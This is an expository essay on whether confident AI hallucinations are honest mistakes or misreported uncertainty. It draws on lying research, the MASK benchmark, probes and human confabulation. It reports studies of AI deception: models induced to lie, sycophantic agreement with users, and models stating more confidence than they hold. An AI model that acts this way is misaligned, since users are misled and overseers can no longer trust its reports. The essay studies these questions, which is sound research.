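# Are Confident AI Hallucinations Sincere Errors or Misreported Uncertainty?

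## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state invented facts in the same assured wording as real ones. This is usually called hallucination. If someone asks where Brenda Johnston was born, and the model learned nothing about anyone by that name in training, it may still answer "Portland", an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Asked the same about Barack Obama, it answers "Honolulu" in the same tone. A reader who knows neither person can't tell which answer to trust.

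When the model answered "Portland", it may have had something like a firm false belief, because training had left a strong link between that name and that city. In that case the model resembles a person who misremembers a date and gives it in good faith. Or it may have had very little information to go on, with some internal state reflecting that, and still stated the answer without qualification. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to students who bluff on written exams by giving plausible answers in which they have little confidence. It is also possible that the model has no beliefs at all, in which case "honest mistake" and "bluff" are both wrong descriptions, because there was no belief for the sentence to match or misrepresent.

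All three readings have serious defenders. Ordinary vocabulary makes it hard to choose between them fairly, because anyone who says a model "knows", "thinks" or "is sure" has already assumed an answer. So it helps to start with what a model physically does.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers in those layers are called activations. It then outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

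The model learns these probabilities by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the statements in that text aren't labeled true or false. Developers then use example answers and rewards to turn the predictor into an assistant, a stage called post-training.

The probabilities for possible next tokens also fix a probability for every complete answer. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is the product of the separate steps:

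P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

with every factor also depending on the question. The whole set of these probabilities is the output distribution. Take some made-up numbers. For Obama's birthplace, "Honolulu" might have probability 0.95. For Brenda Johnston's, "Portland" might have 0.09, "Chicago" 0.07 and "London" 0.05, with hundreds of other places sharing the remainder. The draw has to land somewhere. If it lands on Portland, the reader gets a sentence built exactly like the one about Obama, and the 0.09 appears nowhere in it.

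If asked again, the model might well answer Chicago. Kalai and his co-authors saw answers vary in this way when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities measure uncertainty over wordings, and one claim can have many wordings. The 0.09 therefore cannot be read directly as the model's degree of belief that Brenda Johnston comes from Portland. "Portland", "Portland, Oregon" and "the Portland area" split the probability between them, so each may have a low probability even when the claim they share does not. An experimenter can add up the variants of a one-word answer, but a complicated claim has too many paraphrases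 to list.

The fact that a model works by picking next words doesn't show that it can't believe anything, or that the question of its sincerity never arises, as some people conclude. Kalai and his co-authors observe that, statistically, producing text one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker, who does the same. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. This doesn't show that models have beliefs, only that an argument against their having them needs some other basis.

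Researchers can also look for doubt in the model's activations, not only in its output distribution. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. To build one that predicts errors, experimenters ask the model a set of questions, record its activations as it answers, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train the classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations, to predict those marks, and test it on answers not used in training. If it does well, the activations contain information about which answers are wrong. But the probe is separate from the model, so its success does not show whether the model uses that information when it produces an answer.

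Internal uncertainty can then mean any state of the model that tracks how likely its answer is to be wrong, whether an observer reads that state from the output distribution or from the activations. This definition deliberately requires only that something in the model differ systematically between answers that tend to be right and answers that tend to be wrong. The model doesn't have to feel doubt or notice that state.

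### Which falsehoods count

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying automatic summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to include factually wrong statements.

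These usages can conflict. In an example from the same paper, a model reads a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues want to settle such disputes by requiring every test to specify its reference world, the body of facts used to judge the output. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. Kalai and colleagues, who need a definition for mathematical proofs, count plausible falsehoods as a special case of error. They also mention a rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

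These definitions leave out how sure the answer sounds, which matters most for the question of sincerity. Other definitions include it, such as the one in OpenAI's explainer, which describes cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version of the statistical argument, describe "confident, plausible falsehoods" and report that they persist even in state-of-the-art models. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, go further and count an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to consider, not a hallucination.

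It is more useful here to define a hallucination narrowly, as a false statement that a language model makes with no sign of doubt. If "Portland" is the wrong answer, stating it flatly is a hallucination, while "Possibly Portland, but I have no reliable information about her" is a wrong guess presented as a guess. "I don't know" is an abstention. Liu and his co-authors similarly ask evaluators not to treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim in a test.

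Defining the term by wording usefully leaves the main question open, because "no sign of doubt" describes only the text, not whether there was any doubt behind it. But the definition excludes lucky guesses. If Brenda Johnston really did come from Portland, the same unhedged sentence, produced from the same low probability, would be true and so not a hallucination. Any problem with its confident wording would remain. Lucky guesses don't draw complaints, but they raise the sincerity question just as much as unlucky ones.

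Expressed confidence is how sure the wording of an answer sounds to a reader. It covers explicit phrases ("I'm 90% sure", "I may be mistaken") and the confidence that a flat statement implies. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls this property decisiveness and compares it, answer by answer, with the model's internal confidence. The wording matters because, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, people currently judge a model's confidence solely from the language it produces.

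But how much knowledge a flat statement implies depends on the context. In a quiz where the rules tell everyone to guess, answering just "Portland" implies very little. In the birthday example, the user asked for a date only if the model knew it, so giving any date implied that it did.

### Truthfulness, honesty and the half-believed statement

The standard distinction in this area comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for rules on what AI systems may assert. They define three properties:

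- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

These are the strict definitions, but in practice Evans and his co-authors also call a system truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But a truthful system need not be honest, since it could make only true statements while believing none of them.

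The distinction works well in simple cases. If the model firmly believes that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, and she wasn't, then the answer "Portland" is honest but untrue, because the belief is wrong. If the model firmly believes she was born in Salem but answers "Portland", the answer is dishonest, even if it happens to be correct.

But these definitions treat belief as something a system either has or lacks, when confidence can fall in between. A speaker might think it somewhat more likely than not that a woman was born in Portland, yet say "She was born in Portland" without qualification. If a weak belief is enough, the statement is honest by the definition, even though it leaves the listener far more confident than the speaker. If only a strong belief counts, the statement is dishonest, and so is much of ordinary conversation. The definition doesn't specify how strong the belief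 must be.

Evans and his co-authors address overconfidence as part of truthfulness. They say a statement more likely to be true than false could still be unacceptable if its wording suggested much more confidence than it deserved. They also list good calibration and openness about the limits of one's knowledge among the marks of a "broadly" truthful system. Their definition of honesty, however, is all-or-nothing. They considered it unclear which beliefs, if any, the models of 2021 had.

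Philosophers who write about lying describe belief more precisely using credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certain it is false) and 1 (certain it is true). Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* treats insincerity as a matter of degree, based on the gap between how strongly a speaker believes something and how strongly the sentence expresses that belief. In his example, a politician tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. The sentence has no qualifier, so it expresses outright belief. Marsili holds that a politician with a credence of 0.75 has not lied, since he thinks the statement is probably true, but that he has misrepresented how strongly he believes it and may well mislead. If the politician thinks the statement is more likely false than true, he has lied.

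Suppose a person has a credence of 0.09 in Portland and no higher credence in any other city. Portland is their best guess, but they think it far more likely false than true, so flatly asserting it would be a lie by Marsili's threshold. That seems harsh, but when a question has many possible answers, the best available answer can still be one the speaker ought to disbelieve. Whether this applies to a model depends on whether its 0.09 is a credence at all, which is much disputed.

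Later work on AI has broadened the notion of honesty to cover half-believed statements. Lin and her co-authors call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent its internal states. By this definition, a model that expresses more certainty than it has fails to be honest, whether or not it counts as believing the claim. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge (recognising what one knows and doesn't know) and self-expression (conveying one's knowledge faithfully). On this view, a model can fall short of honesty just by failing to recognise its own ignorance, which in a person would normally count only as a mistake.

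A sincere error is a false statement expressed with no more confidence than the speaker has. Misreported uncertainty is a statement whose expressed confidence exceeds the speaker's internal confidence. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive, so misreporting in this sense is much weaker than lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes and is made to get someone to accept it as true. For that reason, it distinguishes hallucination from lying.

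Their working definition of belief bears on the third reading of the Portland case. They count as a belief any answer a model gives consistently when it is under no pressure to deceive, leaving aside whether models believe things in the human sense. Where the answers conflict or show a lack of knowledge, they record "no belief". By that rule, the model that gave three different birthdays had no belief about the birthday, so its answers were neither lies nor sincere errors. The rule seems sensible for a benchmark, but a wide spread of weak credences might describe the same behaviour equally well.

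The choice between these descriptions affects how developers should respond to hallucinations. Yona and her co-authors reserve the phrase "honest mistakes" for errors about which the model is genuinely confident, and argue that only more knowledge can fix them, because the model has no internal doubt to report. Where the model is internally uncertain, better reporting would help at once, since the model could keep the same answer and mark it as a guess. A developer who takes misreports for honest mistakes will spend effort adding facts when the model could have reported doubt it already had, while the opposite error leads developers to train a model to express doubts it doesn't have. If sincerity doesn't apply to models at all, it may be sensible to judge their statements without considering their beliefs. Evans and his co-authors recommend standards of truthfulness over standards of honesty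 partly because truthfulness can be assessed without an account of what an AI system believes.

### Two ways to score confidence

Much of the evidence consists of confidence scores, where each answer is given a number that might come from the output distribution, a probe, or the model's own words. Such a score can be good in two different ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Among all the answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be right. In symbols, a score is perfectly calibrated if

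Pr(correct | score = p) = p for every value p that occurs.

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and her co-authors give an example in which a score has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a score of 0.6. The calibration is perfect, since 60% of the answers scored 0.6 are correct. But the score is the same for Brenda Johnston as for Barack Obama, so a user who wanted to discard the 40 errors couldn't use it to find them.

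If each of the 60 right answers instead gets a score of 0.9 and each of the 40 wrong ones gets 0.8, calibration is terrible, because answers scored 0.8 should be right four times in five and are never right. But discrimination is perfect, because a cut-off at 0.85 removes every error and keeps every correct answer.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that pass a cut-off against the share of wrong answers that pass it, as the cut-off varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The exception is the pair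 with 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that gives every answer 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5.

Discrimination is usually more informative than calibration about whether a confident error is sincere. The claim that a model registers "Portland" as unreliable implies that it registers "Honolulu" differently, and a model can be well calibrated across a thousand questions without any such difference.

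Neither measure tests whether a model's words match its internal state. Yona and her co-authors call that match faithful uncertainty, and it must hold for each answer, so if the internal confidence is 0.6, the wording should convey about 0.6. A model that is internally certain of a falsehood and states it flatly is still perfectly faithful, and its statement is a sincere error. Calibrated wording doesn't guarantee faithfulness because, as Lin and her co-authors warn, a model could produce it by imitating a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

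## The view that hallucinations are honest mistakes

Researchers who study lying in language models usually set hallucinations aside at the start, because a model can't lie about something it doesn't know. When someone asks where Brenda Johnston was born, the model has no true answer to conceal, so "Portland" is just wrong. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. A dishonest statement contradicts what the speaker believes.
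2. A model that hallucinates has no better answer that it is hiding.
3. The answer it gives is its best guess.
4. So the answer is a mistake and not a lie.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model "knows" the correct one, and write that hallucinations are often "honest mistakes". By "knows" they mean that the model answers correctly when asked in the ordinary way. They collected more than 20,000 questions, kept for each model only those it answered correctly at temperature zero, and then instructed or trained the models to lie about them. In one sample dialogue, the speaker notes privately that the capital of Spain is Madrid but says aloud that it is Berlin.

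Later work keeps the distinction. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) call hallucinations "unintentional falsehoods" and say a model lies only when it "knowingly generates falsehoods to achieve an ulterior objective". *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) similarly defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

Huan and his co-authors also show what a hidden better answer looks like. They told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to make up an answer to "Who is Jeff Bezos?", and it described a line cook from New Orleans. When they switched off 20 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, the model answered the same prompt by describing the founder of Amazon. On questions that the model rarely got wrong but almost always lied about when told to,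 switching off 12 heads brought false answers down to the ordinary error rate. So the model had a correct answer behind the lie, and gave it once the researchers disabled the lying. If the model learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it has no such answer to recover. But the experiment supports the honest-mistake view only indirectly, because the researchers picked questions the model could answer and didn't look at what happens inside it when it can't.

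### Testing for contradiction

The MASK benchmark turns the first premise into a test. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 (11.4%). One prompt pressures the model to say something false without telling it to lie, for example by asking for a press statement that works better if poverty looks low. Other prompts ask neutrally about the same proposition three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model extracts the value given in each reply, and a program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from a consistent neutral answer, Ren and colleagues count it as a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the facts.

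Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). A test that scored every falsehood as dishonest would have mixed up these two trends. GPT-4o also seems able to report its lies. When the researchers asked it afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth, its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

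This test counts an ordinary hallucination as honest. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Suppose one of those models gives the same invented title whenever someone asks neutrally, then includes it when a conference organiser requests a flattering introduction for Kalai. The statement would be classed as honest but inaccurate, because it matches the model's recorded belief and that belief is false. If the neutral answers had differed, the evaluators would have recorded "no belief", and the introduction still wouldn't count as a lie.

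When the model is under no pressure, the result is settled in advance. MASK treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, and an everyday hallucination is such an answer, so comparing it with the model's belief means comparing it with itself. Pacchiardi et al. discard every question the model gets wrong before their test begins. Both methods are sensible for studying lies, but neither produces any evidence that hallucinations are sincere.

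Reported scores can hide this. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment that uses MASK, counts a response as honest when the evaluators can't determine what the model knows, because they have nothing to compare the response with. The resulting score therefore includes responses whose honesty is unknown. The report also gives a "normalized" score that leaves those responses out.

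### Whether dishonesty needs a contradiction

Philosophers disagree about the first premise even when the speaker is a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition requires a speaker to believe that the statement is false and to intend the listener to believe it. Thomas Carson objects that the speaker only needs to lack the belief that the statement is true, or to think it probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying.

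Evans and colleagues also set a stricter standard than MASK, because they require an honest system to assert only what it believes. Under MASK, the model that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday would not count as dishonest, because the model had no belief to contradict. By the stricter standard, it was dishonest all three times because it asserted dates it didn't believe.

A contradiction test also ignores how confident a statement sounds. Suppose a model answers a neutral question with "Probably about 11%, but I'm not certant", then tells an impatient official, "It was 11%, no question." Comparing the figures reveals no contradiction, but the model expressed far more confidence under pressure. Graded accounts of insincerity are meant to handle such cases.

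*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tries to measure something close to this. It asks models to rate how likely each answer is to be correct (*b*) and how confident they are in defending it (*c*). The difference, *c* − *b*, is the "belief-commitment gap". A model that rates an answer 0.4 for truth and 0.9 for defence has a gap of 0.5 without having contradicted itself. Both numbers are the model's own reports, though, and the paper cautions that they don't directly establish an internal belief.

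Sometimes a model writes down doubt that its final answer omits. Code World Model scored higher on honesty when it reasoned in text before answering. Its evaluators explain that the reasoning often revealed the model's knowledge or uncertainty, even when the final answer did not. This is an odd reason for a higher honesty score, because someone who reads only the final answer never sees the doubt.

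### Whether the model has something better to say

The second premise is plausible if "a better answer" means a better guess at the city, but much less plausible if it means a better reply. "I don't know" and "Possibly Portland, but I have no reliable information about her" are both better replies to the question about Brenda Johnston. The model needs no facts about her to give either one, only some internal uncertainty that can influence its output. Whether models have this is an empirical question, but the honest-mistake argument assumes they don't.

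In other cases the model does have a better answer. Pacchiardi and his co-authors mention sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion even if it would normally answer differently. The false statement may look exactly like a hallucination to the user, but a neutral question would have gotten a correct answer. So the argument can apply only to falsehoods that come from missing or mistaken knowledge, and nobody can identify those from the sentence alone.

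### Whether the answer is a best guess

By Marsili's threshold, Portland's 0.09 is far too low for an honest assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) give the honest-mistake view its best support in *Assertion is Weak*, where they argue that both belief and assertion require much less confidence than philosophers usually suppose. In one example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks who will win, it seems fine to answer "It'll be Claire," although her chance is only one in four.

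Their explanation is that a good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. "Somebody in the office will win" is certain to be true but tells the listener nothing. A speaker who names Claire accepts a large risk of error to say something useful. On this account, you believe whatever follows from your best guess about the question at hand, so a model that gives Portland a probability of 0.09, higher than any other answer, could believe "Portland" and assert it honestly.

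Not everyone accepts that belief requires so little. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies to the linguistic arguments for this account, which rest on how people use "believe" and "think". Other everyday expressions for attributing belief fail the same tests, so the ordinary concept of belief may be stronger than those two verbs suggest. People also decline to answer questions by saying "I don't know", which would be a strange excuse if an answer required only a best guess.

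Even if a best guess is enough, the model's answer has to be its best guess. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine Liam, who thinks it 55% likely that a friend will bring Indian food and 25% likely that he will bring Chinese. It would be unremarkable for Liam to say "He'll bring Indian", but weird for him to say "He'll bring Chinese". A language model that picks its words by a weighted random draw often makes the second kind of statement. With the made-up figures for Brenda Johnston, it names somewhere other than Portland, the most probable answer, in 91% of draws. If those probabilities are anything like credences, most of its answers aren't its best guess, and the third premise fails for them. Defenders could fairly say that Chicago, at 0.07, is nearly as good a guess as Portland, but the draw can also pick a town with a probability of 0.001.

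### Flat wording as a default style

Defenders can accept that the model was unsure and still deny that it misreported anything. They can argue that a sentence like "She was born in Portland" is simply how a model answers questions, and that leaving out a hedge doesn't report confidence. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a game-show contestant who admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began, is told to guess, and says, "The war started in 1760." The answer has no hedge, but it misleads nobody. Mandelkern and Dorst propose that a speaker who asserts something acts as if certain of it, but only during that one speech act. They call this "epistemic posturing" and hold that listeners can't infer from it that the speaker is certain.

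Unlike the contestant's audience, a chatbot's users generally don't know they are getting a guess. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment in which 25 people saw hard trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on explicitly confident ones.

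Rathi and his co-authors found that bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so the same degree of hedging can convey different amounts of doubt in different languages. But a default style excuses a speaker only if listeners know it is a default, and these participants treated plain wording as a reason to trust the answer.

Mandelkern and Dorst also accept that the standard rises with the stakes. If someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open, a person who isn't sure shouldn't reply "It's open", though "I think it's open" would be fine. So the defence works best for quizzes and idle speculation, and it works badly for a question about a drug dose.

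The default-style defence preserves the model's sincerity, but it makes the model's tone useless to the reader, even when the answer is correct. If flat wording reports no confidence, then "Honolulu" carries no more assurance than "Portland", and users can't tell from the wording which to check. They could make good use of wording that reflected accuracy. In another part of the *Relying on the Unreliable* study, the AI system sounded sure only when it was right and unsure only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones.

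### Being wrong about one's own knowledge

A model that answers "Portland" without hedging when asked where Brenda Johnston was born can make two errors. It can be wrong about her birthplace, and it can wrongly imply that it knows the answer. The honest-mistake argument covers only the first error.

That claim can be sincere too. Someone who misremembers a friend's birthday with complete conviction is wrong about both the date and their own memory, but is reporting what they believe. Some neurological patients also give elaborate false accounts in good faith. A model could be in a similar position if its internal uncertainty is low when it answers wrongly, as sometimes seems to happen. Its confident tone would then match its internal state, and the error would be fully sincere.

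A model is harder to classify if it contains signs of doubt that never reach the process that produces its answer. Evans and his co-authors describe a company spokesperson who says what she believes while other staff know it to be false. She is sincere, yet we might still say that the company lied. They are discussing networks of AI systems with no clear boundaries, but the same puzzle arises inside a single model if a probe can detect doubt that has no effect on the output.

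A contradiction test could target self-knowledge directly. An experimenter would ask neutrally, several times, "Do you know where Brenda Johnston was born?", and separately ask where she was born. A model that consistently answers no to the first question but flatly answers "Portland" to the second has contradicted its own account of what it knows. The three birthdays come close to this, since the user had asked for a date only if the model knew it. They show that the model's implied claim to know the date was false, but not that the model believed it was false, because nobody separately asked whether it knew.

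Passing such a test wouldn't always be a good sign. Evans and his co-authors warn that if training rewards both honesty and some falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. The same could happen with a model's beliefs about its own knowledge. Training that removed its internal doubt without changing its answers would turn misreported uncertainty into sincere error, and the model would be no more accurate. This is one reason Evans and his co-authors prefer a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements, sincere or not, that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

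## Human confabulation as a model for AI hallucination

The clearest cases of people saying false things in good faith come from neurology. HW, a 61-year-old man, had widespread frontal lobe damage after surgery for a brain haemorrhage. In *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch transcribed an interview in which HW said he had married about four months earlier. HW also said he had four children, the eldest aged 32, and laughed, "Not bad for 4 months!" He explained that he and his wife had adopted them. When the interviewer pointed out that his records showed a marriage of over 30 years and asked if that sounded more reasonable, HW said no.

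Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying", a phrase that Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* credits him with coining. He and Asaf Gilboa used it again in a 2002 review, *The cognitive neuroscience of confabulation*. The patient says something false without knowing it is false or intending to deceive anyone. If language models invent answers in a similar way, the honest-mistake view has a precedent in humans.

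### What confabulating patients do

In the nineteenth century, Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in patients, many of them alcoholics with amnesia, who gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened (Schnider, 2003). Korsakoff's syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), but confabulation can also follow a head injury, encephalitis or a burst aneurysm near the front of the brain.

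Most confabulations are ordinary. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, quote a 67-year-old woman who was asked how her illness began. She said that she'd had a bad sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. Her answer was implausible only because of her age. In the studies they review, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. Most were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for one particular episode.

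Moscovitch calls HW's four-month marriage a primary confabulation, which served no purpose and which HW gave as an honest answer to a question. He calls the adoption a secondary confabulation, which HW invented to reconcile such a short marriage with having grown-up children.

Clinicians also separate provoked confabulations, which come in response to questions, from spontaneous ones, which patients produce without prompting. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, asked whether the spontaneous kind is just a more severe form of the provoked. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient produced when recalling a word list; healthy people produce about one. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on an invented story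 at least once.

One woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. She produced no false words in a memory test. Another woman produced 37 in the test, yet she knew where she was, never confabulated in conversation and never acted on a false belief. Schnider and his co-authors concluded that acting on false beliefs and producing false words in a memory test are separate disorders.

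Spontaneous confabulators can be very hard to argue with. Schnider describes a patient in Berne who believed he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" A tax accountant left the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting. Such behaviour is the best evidence that the "honest" in "honest lying" is right, since people don't usually act on stories they know they have made up.

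### How a false memory gets past the checks

Moscovitch's explanation starts with two ways of remembering. Sometimes a cue brings up a memory more or less automatically, as when someone asks where Paris is. A question such as "When were you last in Paris?" usually needs a deliberate search, which he calls strategic retrieval. The person uses what else they know to guide the search until a cue brings up a candidate memory. They then check whether it answers the question and fits their other knowledge. If it doesn't, they search again or give up.

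Moscovitch argues that in confabulating patients, the search brings up something faulty and the check fails to stop it. If the search never starts, the patient gives no answer, which he says is the most common error. He gave four confabulating patients cue words and asked for a personal memory or a historical event. One couldn't produce anything, and she also confabulated least in daily life. The other three confabulated on half the trials they responded to. The word "assassination" prompted a story in which Goliath died by accident during a shooting contest with David that also involved Jesus. So confabulation isn't limited to a patient's own past, which matters for a comparison with chatbots because their inventions are mostly about the world.

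Schnider instead thinks that patients who act on their stories have lost the ability to tell whether a memory concerns the present. His group tested this by showing patients a long series of pictures and asking them to point out repeats. An hour later they showed the same pictures in a new order and asked for repeats within the second series only. All the pictures were now familiar, so patients had to tell whether each one had already appeared in this series or only in the earlier one. Every spontaneous confabulator tested had a larger rise in false alarms than any other amnesic patient or healthy participant.

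*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) reports that brain recordings of healthy people show a distinct response to pictures from the earlier series after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the activity associated with recognising them at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, marks a memory as irrelevant to the present before the person is aware of what the memory is. When damage removes this signal, an old memory feels current from the start, so the patient has no doubt to report.

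That mechanism has little to do with Brenda Johnston's birthplace. It might be a better comparison for a model that names a former prime minister as the current one because most of its training text dates from that person's time in office. Schnider says his theory doesn't cover every form of confabulation.

The philosopher William Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction* (2005), defines confabulation by what is wrong with the person's claim to know something, and leaves the particular brain injury out of it. On his account, someone confabulates if they:

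1. make a claim;
2. believe it;
3. have poor grounds for it;
4. don't know that their grounds are poor;
5. should know this;
6. are confident in the claim.

*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can be accurate. A lucky guess can therefore count as one.

But calling "Portland" a confabulation in Hirstein's sense can't settle whether the model is sincere. It's easy to agree that the model has poor grounds for the answer, but the definition also assumes that the model believes it and doesn't in any sense know how poor those grounds are. Both assumptions are in dispute.

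### Inventions by people without amnesia

People can also invent explanations for their own behaviour while their memory works normally. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported a famous case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to control his epilepsy. The experimenters showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right. They asked him to choose related pictures, and his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

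The snow scene explained the shovel, but that information hadn't reached the hemisphere that produced the answer. Gazzaniga used the name "interpreter" for the system that supplies explanations like this patient's. The case is useful because the correct information was in his brain and even controlled his left hand. An observer could work out that he had seen snow, but it still seems wrong to say he was hiding it.

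One patient with a very unusual brain can't show how often ordinary people do the same. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested 120 people without brain injuries in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected.

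Participants noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Many went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this choice blindness. They also found no difference in how certain, specific or emotional participants' explanations were for real and swapped choices.

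As with "Portland" and "Honolulu", the wording revealed nothing. That doesn't mean participants were pretending to be certain. They were holding the photograph and had good reason to think they had picked it. Nobody switches anything when a model is asked about Brenda Johnston, so its confident answer can't be explained in the same way.

### Brain differences that people can't report

Two brain-imaging studies of ordinary false memories show why a probe's ability to pick out a model's wrong answers doesn't imply that the model knew they were wrong and didn't say so.

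Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, showed 12 healthy adults a video of two people reading out lists of related words. The participants then lay in a scanner and judged whether they had heard various words before. Some were new words closely related to the lists, which people often wrongly remember hearing. The hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories of events, responded about equally to the words they had heard and the related new ones. The neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus responded more strongly to the words they had heard.

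Slotnick and Schacter (2004) used abstract shapes in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*. Participants studied some shapes and later saw them again, mixed with similar shapes they hadn't studied. When participants called a shape "old", early visual areas of the brain were more active if they had studied it. Later visual areas responded similarly to both kinds of shape. Slotnick and Schacter suggest that people may have no conscious access to the difference in the early visual areas.

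A brain can respond differently to a true memory and a false one while the person sincerely accepts both. With a good enough scanner, a scientist might be able to use the difference to pick out some false memories, but nobody would accuse the person of lying on that basis. By the same reasoning, a successful probe doesn't show that a model misreported anything.

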